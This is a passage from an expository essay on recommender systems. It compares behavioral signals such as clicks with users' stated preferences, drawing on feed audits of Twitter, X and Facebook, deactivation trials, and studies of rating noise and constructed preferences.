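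Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots, tools and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Paleobiologists study fossils to learn how life evolved. Something unobservable can still exist, and what counts as observable changes as instruments improve. Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to rule out what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains, as evidence about what they want. Schipper, another economist, argues that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

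The hooked and contented viewers differ even by Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, because they choose differently when the weather improves or a break appears. A theory that treats them alike will mispredict some of their choices. The disagreement is about people who would choose alike in every possible situation, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Gul and Pesendorfer can consistently say that no difference remains between two such people.

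But defining preference as choice gives little support to a company that claims its recommender is good for users. If "she prefers it" means only "she chooses it", then giving people what they prefer means giving them what they choose, and whether this makes them better off is a separate question. A company that tells its members it finds films they will enjoy is making a claim about their minds, which this definition does not cover. Gul and Pesendorfer were mainly describing how economists should explain behavior, and they were skeptical of most claims about welfare.

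Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the coherent preferences underneath. Their objection, that a person may have no such preferences, is harder for the critics of behaviorism to answer. The member who wants comedies after work, documentaries on Sundays and less television in January may not have one hidden ranking that explains all three. In Hadamard's terms, the problem would then have no solution, and an estimate of what she really wants would partly be a product of the method. The model of the scrolling session avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the user has a deliberate side with stable values.

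### How far a partial answer goes

Even if behavior alone does not determine what a person wants, one can argue that a service rarely needs a complete answer. Researchers improved search results by correcting clicks for position bias, without understanding everything in the searcher's mind. Kleinberg and colleagues use this example in *The Inversion Problem* and propose that an imperfect inference can still give a range of possible mental states, much as a poll gives a margin of error.

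Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that choices alone cannot support any analysis of people's well-being, but that choices combined with further assumptions can reveal both what people want and what mistakes they make. For example, assume that people who bet on a coin care only about the money. If someone accepts worse odds on tails after a run of heads, we can then infer that he has a mistaken belief about coins rather than a fondness for tails.

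Other economists have tried to infer preferences from choices with almost no assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. When choices conflict, they leave the two unranked. This could easily leave most options unranked, but Bouacida and Martin (2019) tested the rule and a similar one on standard laboratory and field data and found that, for most people, the rules leave little ambiguity about what to select.

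That result is encouraging for inconsistent choices but less informative about consistent ones, because Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules choice. If a member plays another episode every night when she could have gone to bed, the criterion ranks the episode above sleep, however much she regrets it in the morning. Little ambiguity therefore means that her choices are consistent, but they would also be consistent if she had a firm habit she wanted to break.

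In the scrolling model, even a partial answer from a viewer can reveal a lot about her benefit. Suppose a service knows that W = 1 and v = 1.5, and that she visits and stays for 14 items on average, but does not know p or q. Her benefit could then be anywhere from 0 to 7. If she says she usually means to stay for 10 to 12 items, the range narrows to between 1 and 4. This estimate is still imprecise, but it rules out both the contented viewer and one who gets nothing from her visits.

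If a new version of the feed raises her average session to 15 items and the service has no survey, her benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5. That is almost the same range as before, so the service cannot tell whether the change helped her. She gained half a unit if she also meant to stay one item longer, and lost one unit otherwise.

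## Experiments that compare what users do with what they say they want

The scrolling model shows that what users do can differ from what benefits them, but not whether it does in real feeds. To find out, researchers need a record of what people do (or the feed that a service has built from it) and the same people's stated judgments. Since 2023 several teams have collected both kinds of data from Twitter and Facebook users. Others have changed people's feeds, or paid them to leave a service, and measured the effects.

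### An audit of twenty tweets per person

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. The 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of her engagement-ranked feed, while an overlay kept her from seeing them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts she followed. They left out advertisements and showed her the twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they asked which emotions its author expressed, how it made her feel, and whether she wanted to be shown tweets like it. If she called a tweet political, they also asked which way it leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side.

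The chronological feed is a baseline that accounts for whom a user has chosen to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both feeds, so extra anger in the ranked feed must come from Twitter's selection. Milli and colleagues also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking of their 26 outcomes afterwards.

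| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

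If the scores followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the chronological feed in about 63 of 100 pairs. Users would want the ranked tweet more in about 52 of 100 pairs. Among political tweets, they would want the chronological tweet more in about 55 of 100 pairs.

The last two rows matter most for the critique. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so Twitter could fairly have claimed that its ranking served what people say they want. But for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, while the ranking favored angrier and more partisan ones. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its rankings for whether people come back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

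The audit used the ranked feed as a stand-in for behavior, on the grounds that Twitter built the feed to maximize engagement. It did not compare each participant's clicks with their answers. The ranked feed could also include accounts that a user did not follow, so some of the dislike of its political tweets may be dislike of hearing politics from strangers. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit covered only one moment. Over time, a ranked feed also influences whom people follow, which changes the chronological feed it is compared with.

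Milli and colleagues then asked what a feed would look like if it followed participants' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of her twenty or so tweets, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory and not part of their published plan. Compared with the ranked feed, the new one contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

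Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The feed based on stated preferences also did not differ significantly from the engagement-ranked feed in how it made readers feel about either side. A feed built on stated preferences may therefore be calmer partly because it shows people views they already hold. That could be an effect of the small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, and users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without showing readers more from their own side.

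### Some actions match people's values better than others

The audit compares stated preferences with a feed that mixes many kinds of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separated these kinds of engagement. In September and October 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American users of X and asked them how important the 19 basic values on a standard list were to them, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model labeled the values expressed in each post.

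The researchers compared users' values with the values in posts using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. But X's ranking tended to promote posts expressing values that users considered less important, and the correlation between users' values and those the ranking amplified was −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

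The participants' actions help explain this. Posts that they liked or reposted expressed values fairly close to their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. Posts that they replied to matched much less well, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people reply to argue. Twitter's published weights of 2023 favored replies heavily over likes, so X appears to have prioritized the action that matched users' values least. A company could narrow the gap by changing its weights, without surveying users.

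Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test this explanation. They have little data on replies, which made up 6.8% of engagement events. That would be about 65 of the 961 events they could label. A person's values are also an indirect guide to what she wants to read. Someone who cares most about nature may still want her feed to cover crime.

### Snap decisions on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argued that people's actions differ most from what they want when they act quickly and without thinking, so a system trained on quick actions should reproduce more of the error. They tested this on prejudice, since people may favor their own group in a snap decision but not in a considered one.

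In a laboratory experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers' names, which suggested race and gender, to the films. Some participants had five minutes, a clock counting down in milliseconds and a warning that time was short. The rest had fifteen minutes, a slower clock and an assurance that they had plenty of time. Participants picked about 17.8% of the films recommended by someone outside their group. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name belonged to their own group. For the others, the difference was 1.4 points, and the evidence for it was weak.

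A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce this pattern. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

Agan and colleagues then trained simple recommenders on the choices. In the first experiment, the one trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, against about one place for the one trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the differences were 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones. A recommender can turn a tiny difference in choices into a visible difference in rank because sorting ignores how far apart the predictions are. If it predicts an 18.3% chance for one film and 17.8% for another, it always ranks the first one higher. In the second experiment, the recommender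 trained on rushed choices was more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices, even though the rushed participants were no more biased than the unhurried ones. Part of that difference may come from chance patterns in the training data that the sorting magnified.

The Facebook evidence is stronger. Interviewers watched over Zoom as 662 American users opened their News Feeds, and recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each poster. The users rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 for how much they wanted to see it. Among posts that a user rated equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The ratings themselves did not favor posts by people of the user's own race or of other races. The researchers also compared Hindus and Muslims in a study of 200 users in India and found a gap of 1.11 places.

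For 104 of the American users, the interviewers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Across these users, people of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. The three percentages come from different sets of posts, so the comparison is loose, but few other comparisons cover the same users' stated wishes, feeds and actions.

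Agan and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. They detected no favoritism among 436 of the American users, and their data rule out a gap larger than about 0.19 places. The estimate for Indian users was also small, about a fifth of a place, but less precise.

The feed and the friend suggestions are run by the same company in the same country and share many users, but people seem to use them in different frames of mind. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post, on all nine measures. If users had wanted to see less of other groups, the friend suggestions and the ratings of posts should also have favored users' own groups, but only the feed, where people act fast, did so.

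Other differences between the features could produce the same result, and Agan and colleagues concede that the comparison does not isolate automatic behavior cleanly. Facebook may base friend suggestions mostly on shared friends, in which case how quickly users click would have little effect on them. The interviewers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend, and a familiar person may be someone the user avoids. Both audits tested only the order of the first 60 items, so they would not have detected whether Facebook mostly suggested friends of the user's own race.

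Milli and colleagues point out that in their Twitter study, ranking by stated preference increased people's exposure to their own political side, whereas on Facebook it reduced favoritism toward people's own race or religion. People may favor their racial group mostly by reflex and their political side on purpose. If so, asking people what they want would reduce racial bias but reinforce political bias.

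### Coins and clicks

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared how Americans aged 18 to 24 interacted with posts and what they said they wanted to see. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan outlets. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not interact more with such posts in the mock feed.

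The analysis covers only 20 people, and it cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and screened out four who did not. Of the 38 people who reached that screening, 34 had a gap, but the criterion was easy to meet. A participant qualified by reacting to a single low-quality post of a type that received no more than one coin. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a person with almost no preference could easily qualify. Participants also reacted to posts under a time limit but had a chance to reflect during the coin task, so the gap could come from haste as well as from any lasting conflict.

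In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional young users and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues then showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement each had originally received on Facebook. The hand-built feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and some described the engagement feed as stressful. The hand-built feeds were about as politically diverse as the engagement feed, which is more encouraging than the result on Twitter.

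But these participants were choosing news for a fictional student, so they may have picked what a student ought to read, much as some Netflix members gave five stars to documentaries they did not watch. They were also comparing a feed they had just spent time building with an unpersonalized one based on strangers' clicks. Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they thought a company's goal is to hold people's attention, and the other two did so because they could not tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

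### Switching people between feeds

Audits ask people about a feed at one moment, while experiments that assign people to different feeds for weeks can show what happens as they keep using them. Companies have run the longest of these experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, reports that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it.

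Chronological feeds lose users compared with engagement-ranked feeds, which is the most awkward finding for the critics. If engagement ranking mostly served impulses that people regret, some of them should eventually have drifted away from it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by clicks, since ranked feeds also use other signals and chronological feeds usually include some quality filters. Retention is also a behavior, so it has the weakness that critics object to. But leaving a service is a more deliberate choice than pausing on a post, and a user who stays for years has had many chances to leave.

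Academic experiments have mostly looked for political effects. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, an experiment they reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Users' political attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not change significantly. They spent much less time on both services and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed is therefore a poor model of a feed that gives people what they say they want.

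In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They paid the 4,965 participants, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Earlier evidence that feeds can change people as well as reflect them came mostly from simulations, so this result strengthens that claim. The increase in engagement does not show that users liked the ranked feed better.

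One smaller result suggests that what users do and what they say they want need not conflict. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds. Users in the audit often said they did not want such posts. With these posts lower in their feeds, participants in the experiment liked and shared posts about as often as before.

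### Leaving altogether

Critics of engagement-driven feeds often cite evidence that people become happier when they leave social media. The best-known trial is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues. They paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left freed up about an hour a day and reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. They also knew less about the news.

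A much larger pair of trials by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, published in 2025, covered about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the other for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.041 on Instagram. In exploratory analyses, the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mostly from women under 25.

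People who leave seem to feel slightly better on average. By the bell-curve rule used for the tweets, if we randomly picked one person who took the long break and one who did not, the first would report feeling better 51 to 53 times in 100. Participants knew they had left, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. The 2018 trial included only users willing to leave for a modest payment, so it missed those who valued Facebook most.

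The trials are even weaker evidence about ranking. A person who deactivates Facebook loses family photographs, local groups and notifications along with the engagement-ranked feed. Any of these losses could explain the change in mood, and deactivating a Facebook that ranked posts by survey answers might have the same effect. The trials support the claim that heavy use does not guarantee benefit, but they do not show that behaviorist design caused the change in mood.

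### When the two measures disagree

None of these studies has a third measure that could show whether the action or the answer was closer to what a person wanted. Agan and colleagues "for convenience" treat slow choices as preferences, and Kim and colleagues argue that coins are the better proxy because people had time to think. Both are assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. Surveys don't remove the need for such assumptions, because survey answers have errors too.

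The 2018 Facebook trial comes closest to showing whether behavior or self-report is the better guide to what users want. At the start, the typical user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests they valued it highly. After the payments ended, those who had left used Facebook over a fifth less than the others did. This brought their behavior closer to what they reported about their mood, so their earlier use was probably due in part to habit. But a month away is also long enough to form a new habit, so their lower use may not show what they really wanted either.

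## How reliable are the things people say they want?

Engineers who trust logs over surveys often cite Xavier Amatriain's claim that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". In talks from around 2015, he argued that logs are more plentiful than ratings, record what people do rather than how they see themselves, are closer to what the company wants to increase, and agree better with A/B tests. He also warned that some signals, such as clicks on clickbait, are poor guides to whether people keep using a service, and he advised combining implicit and explicit data. Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that the applications where his claim holds are mostly in media and online shopping.

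### What "beat" means

Viewing logs have a built-in advantage over ratings when an A/B test counts hours watched, just as they do when the test is predicting future viewing. If Netflix judged its recommender by asking members at the end of each month whether they were glad they had watched what they did, ratings might do better than logs.

However, behavior can help even when the goal is to predict ratings. Maciej Kula's *Implicit and Explicit Recommender Systems* describes an experiment in which Harald Steck (2010) trained two models on the same star ratings. One learned only from the ratings people had given. The other learned to predict whether a person would give a film five stars, and counted every film without a five-star rating from that person as a no, even if they had never rated it. The second model ranked films better, and Kula got the same result when he repeated the test.

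Kula argues that people mostly watch films they expect to like, so the decision to watch is evidence of what they like. Suppose that 90% of the people who watch a horror film love it, but one member has only a 2% chance of choosing it. She has a 40% chance of choosing a comedy that 60% of its viewers love. A model that uses only ratings ranks the horror film first. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1.8% chance that she will watch and love the horror film, and a 24% chance for the comedy.

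*Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013), a blog post about Spotify's approach, adds that a table of play counts has no missing entries, because a zero means the user never played the track. These arguments give engineers a good reason to use behavioral data, but they don't justify ignoring what people say when it conflicts with that data.

### The same person, asked twice

A better reason to distrust ratings is that people rate the same thing differently at different times. In 1995, Hill and colleagues at Bellcore had 22 users rate films again after six weeks. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, which is high but well short of perfect.

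In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had MovieLens members re-rate 40 films that they had earlier given two, three or four stars. Members repeated their earlier rating only about 60% of the time. For some films, the page showed a "predicted" rating that the researchers had set one star above or below the member's earlier one, and the new ratings moved toward the prediction. This is more serious than forgetfulness, because a service that shows its predictions will collect ratings that partly repeat them, and will then train on those ratings.

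In the most detailed of these studies, *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had 118 people rate the same 100 films three times, with at least a day between the first two rounds and at least 15 days before the third. The root mean square difference between a person's ratings in two rounds ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which rounds and films they compared.

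In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers in five rounds and used the ratings to score three very simple recommenders. One, which just repeated each person's first rating, could rank best or worst depending on which ratings they scored it against.

### The magic barrier

If people's ratings wobble, no algorithm can predict them perfectly. Researchers call the lowest error that any algorithm can reach the magic barrier. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by splitting each rating into two parts:

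rating = the person's average rating of this item, if she rated it many times + noise

An algorithm that knew the average rating each person would give a film if asked many times would still miss each actual rating by its noise, meaning its distance from that average. The lowest error an algorithm can reach, called the magic barrier, is therefore the standard deviation of the noise. Researchers can estimate it by asking people to rate the same things again.

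| Film | First rating | Second rating | Average | Mean squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Documentary | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Thriller | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Musical | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The last column averages 0.125, so Said and Bellogín's procedure gives an estimate of √0.125, or 0.35 stars. With only two ratings per film, this is too low, because the midpoint of two ratings is usually closer to them than her long-run average is. The standard correction doubles the variance and gives a barrier of 0.5 stars. An algorithm that predicts her ratings with an error of 0.4, below the barrier, has probably learned some of her slips along with her taste. Squared errors add, so an algorithm that misses her true averages by 0.5 would have a total error of √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71.

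The same calculation can be applied to the study with 118 people. Both ratings in a pair contain noise, so the difference between them is √2 times as large as the noise in either one. Dividing 0.56 and 0.82 by √2 gives a barrier of about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. The winning entry in the Netflix contest had an error of about 0.86 on the contest's test data. Noise of this size would account for between a fifth and somewhat under half of the winner's squared error. The comparison is rough because the people and films differ, but it suggests that the ratings were noisy and that better algorithms could still have predicted them more accurately.

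Noise is partly a matter of definition. Said and Bellogín collected 6,299 second ratings from 306 users of the film site Moviepilot and compared them with the users' earlier ratings. A user who had outgrown a film since first rating it would have added to the "noise". Said and Bellogín acknowledge that changes of taste, mood and company all affect ratings, and say they lump these together for convenience.

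Noise also makes it hard to rank teams whose scores are close. Jasberg and Sizov calculated that the third and fourth teams on the Netflix leaderboard would have swapped places in about one of four repeats of the contest, and that the order from ninth to twelfth was nearly random. They probably overstate the problem, because their formula treats two teams' scores as independent. The contest scored every team on the same hidden ratings, so an odd rating would have hurt most teams at once.

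One way to reduce noise in ratings is to ask people to rate items again. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a 2011 patent application by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, proposes comparing a person's old and new ratings of an item. If the two are far apart, the software deletes the rating. If they are close, it keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale, which does less harm if it is wrong. They found that people were less consistent in their middling ratings, but that rechecking extreme ratings improved predictions more, because those most influence what the system recommends. The improvement was large, though few people would put up with rating everything twice.

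None of this shows that logs are more consistent than ratings. A member may watch a comedy one evening and a thriller the next with as little reason as she had for changing a film's rating from four to three. Researchers can ask her to rate the film again, but they can't repeat the evening to see whether she would make the same choice.

### Stars, thumbs and the people who use them

Rating scales would be flawed even if everyone were perfectly consistent. Amatriain complained in 2011 that stars are ordinal, as did Said and colleagues in 2025. On an ordinal scale, five stars is better than four and four is better than three, but the steps may not be equal. Averages and root mean square errors assume that they are. Suppose film A gets two ratings of 4, and film B gets a 5 and a 2. Film A wins by 4 to 3.5. But if people reserve five stars for films they adore, so that a 5 is really worth 8 on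 the same scale, the order of the stars stays the same and film B wins by 5 to 4.

People also use the same scale differently. Some give five stars to anything they enjoyed, and others save them for a handful of films. Subtracting each person's average helps, but someone with a low average may be a harsh critic or may have been watching bad films. Studies of picture quality have the same difficulty. Janowski and co-authors write that the meanings of "excellent" and "bad" shift with the range of quality shown and with what viewers expect. In their model, personal bias and inaccuracy each span about 25% of the scale in either direction, which is a full point on a scale from 1 to 5.

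YouTube reported in 2009 that the great majority of its ratings were five stars. It attributed this to people rating videos they loved and not bothering to rate the rest. In effect, viewers were using the five-point scale to show approval, and YouTube replaced it with thumbs up and down the following year.

Netflix also replaced star ratings with thumbs in 2017. *Simple Surveys* (Sengupta, Srebro and Evans, 2019) reports, from the company's statements to the press, that Netflix wanted more ratings and hoped to flatten the distinction between guilty pleasures and great films, so that ratings would match viewing more closely. Thumbs may well predict viewing better, but partly because they discard the information that made star ratings differ from viewing.

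Sengupta and colleagues tested whether simpler rating scales predict people's choices less well. They paid people to rate 80 street scenes, paintings or short animal clips using yes or no, a five-point scale or a slider, and then to choose between 20 pairs. A model trained on the ratings predicted each person's choices. Slider ratings predicted individual choices best, but each answer took 40% to 80% longer. Yes-or-no ratings predicted individual choices poorly but predicted the group's overall ranking best. The study was small, with about 50 people per version, and it compared the scales at equal numbers of answers. Thumbs brought Netflix more ratings, which may have made up for the less accurate individual predictions.

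Ratings also come from an unrepresentative set of experiences, because people rate what they chose. In 2006 Yahoo had 5,400 users of its music service each rate ten randomly chosen songs. Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel and colleagues found that the lowest rating was far more common for these songs than for songs users had chosen to rate. A model trained only on voluntary ratings will therefore overestimate how much people like songs in general.

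When few people answer a survey, those who do can differ from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people watch a film and 600 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied viewers and 6% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the company gets 12 positive answers and 24 negative ones, and concludes that a third of the audience liked the film. Surveying more viewers at these response rates would give the same wrong proportion.

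Finally, people lean toward respectable answers. In polls, about 40% of Americans said they had been to church that week. In 1993 the sociologists Hadaway, Marler and Chaves compared those polls with attendance counts and estimated that the real figure was about half that. The same habit may explain some of the five-star ratings for documentaries on Netflix. Keeping answers private reduces the pressure to sound respectable, but people can also want to look good to themselves.

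### Preferences made up during the question

The objections so far assume that a person has a preference and reports it badly. Some psychologists doubt that she always has one to report. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In one pair of bets, a safe bet and a long shot pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. When asked to choose between such bets, many students took the safe one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people who choose look mainly at the odds, while people who set a price start from the dollars they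 could win and adjust too little. Neither answer is obviously a mistake, but no single ranking of the bets fits both.

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people choose among mental shortcuts depending on the time available, the effort required and how the options are presented. Someone comparing two films with an hour to spare may weigh the cast, length and reviews. If she has a minute to choose from a row of 75 films, she may pick the first one with an actor she recognizes. Her preference then depends partly on the circumstances in which she formed it.

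If this is right, the magic barrier rests on a doubtful assumption, because the equation above holds only if the noise varies around a stable average. For films the assumption looks reasonable. A correlation of 0.83 after six weeks would be hard to explain if people were inventing their answers, and MovieLens members predicted their own later ratings fairly well. The assumption is much less safe for a question like "How much political news do you want?", which few people have considered before being asked.

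But constructed preferences are at least as much of a problem for the behaviorist. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated their experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and the preference reversals persisted even when people played for their own money. People also click in a hurry, choosing among options that the recommender arranged. Anyone who discounts survey answers because the wording helped create them should discount clicks for the same reason, since what appears on the screen helps create them.

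Measuring brain activity doesn't avoid the problem of unreliable self-reports either. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues (2025) note that people struggle to express preferences that are unconscious or hard to quantify. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 people looking at product recommendations, but still asked each person to rate how relevant every product was and how likely they were to buy it.

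### Good intentions

Engineers also point out that people often do not do what they say they will. Psychologists have measured this intention-behavior gap many times, mostly for exercise, diet and medical screening. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review found that intentions explain about 28% of the variation in later behavior. About half of the people who intended to do something did not do it, but only around 7% of those without the intention did it anyway. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36.

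These results favor using logs to forecast viewing, but they do not show that people's stated intentions were false. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of a simple technique in which a person decides in advance when and where to act ("if it is Monday at seven, I will go for a run"). They found that it improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Planning would have made little difference if people had named those goals only because they sounded good, so many of them evidently did want what they said they wanted and had trouble getting started. Some of the gains rest on participants' own reports, and viewing habits may not respond like exercise habits. Still, the finding supports Ekstrand and Willemsen's view that a recommender could help people carry out plans that don't show up in their logs.

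### Noise averages out and bias does not

The case against surveys mixes two kinds of error. Noise pushes answers up as often as down, so it shrinks as answers accumulate. Bias pushes them all the same way, and it is just as large after a million answers as after ten. When both are present,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of observations

Suppose a service wants to know how much its users value crash videos, on a scale where individual survey answers have a standard deviation of 1. Clicks overstate this value by 0.3. The service has enough clicks to make their noise negligible, so the squared error of an estimate based on clicks is 0.3², or 0.09. The table compares this error with the errors of surveys with no bias, a bias of 0.2 and a bias of 0.3.

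| Survey answers | Clicks | Survey, no bias | Survey, bias 0.2 | Survey, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 1.000 | 1.040 | 1.090 |
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.181 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| 21 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.091 |

A single survey answer is about eleven times worse than the clicks, but twelve or more answers to an unbiased survey are better than any number of clicks. This is the critics' best reply to the re-rating studies, which mostly measure noise.

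The reply works for averages over many people, but a recommender has to choose for one person at a time. Twelve answers from twelve members estimate what members in general think of crash videos. If members' values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8, even a perfect estimate of the average has a squared error of 0.64 for a typical member. A single answer from her has a squared error of 1. If the service can estimate her value from clicks to within the same 0.3, the squared error is at most 0.09, much lower than either.

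Asking a user twelve times about one video won't make her answer more reliable, because she will remember what she said and repeat it. The service could ask her about twelve different crash videos and treat the videos as interchangeable, but MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of such prompts. At that rate, getting twelve answers from one person would take 1,000 prompts. This is why companies that use surveys usually train a model to predict the answers of people they did not ask.

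Surveys can be biased too, as the last two columns of the table show. With a bias of 0.2, the service needs 21 answers to do better than it would with clicks, and with a bias of 0.3 no number of answers is enough. Adding half a point to every type of item leaves the ranking unchanged, so bias matters only when it is uneven, for instance if people overstate their interest in documentaries and nothing else. Milli and colleagues averaged answers from 806 Twitter users, so individual mistakes cannot explain why people wanted fewer of the political tweets that the ranking chose. A shared wish to seem above political quarrels could explain some of it.

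To estimate the bias in clicks, an engineer needs a measure of value that she trusts more than clicks, and usually the only candidate is the survey. She can at least test the survey by asking randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. If two wordings give averages 0.4 apart, at least one of them is off by 0.2 or more.

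## Combining small survey samples with large behavioral logs

Survey answers are scarce, and clicks are plentiful but biased. A service can try to offset both problems by asking a small number of people what they want and using their answers to interpret everyone else's clicks.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues offer four proposals along these lines as starting points, because in 2023 they knew of no formal technique that combined psychology with machine learning to infer mental states.

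They suggest comparing more automatic actions with less automatic ones. Clicking on a post takes little thought, and reading an article to the end takes more. If crash videos get many clicks but few people watch them through, an engineer should give those clicks less weight. Giving deliberate actions more weight reduces the bias but does not remove it. Suppose that users favor their own group by 6 points in actions that score 0.9 on a scale of automaticity, and by 4 points in actions that score 0.6. A straight line through these two results predicts no favoritism at zero automaticity, but a curve that flattens out might predict 3 points. The log has no fully deliberate actions to test either prediction, so the engineer needs a psychological theory to choose between them. Effort is also an imperfect guide to value. Replying takes longer than liking, yet Epstein and colleagues found that replies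 on X matched users' values much less well than likes did.

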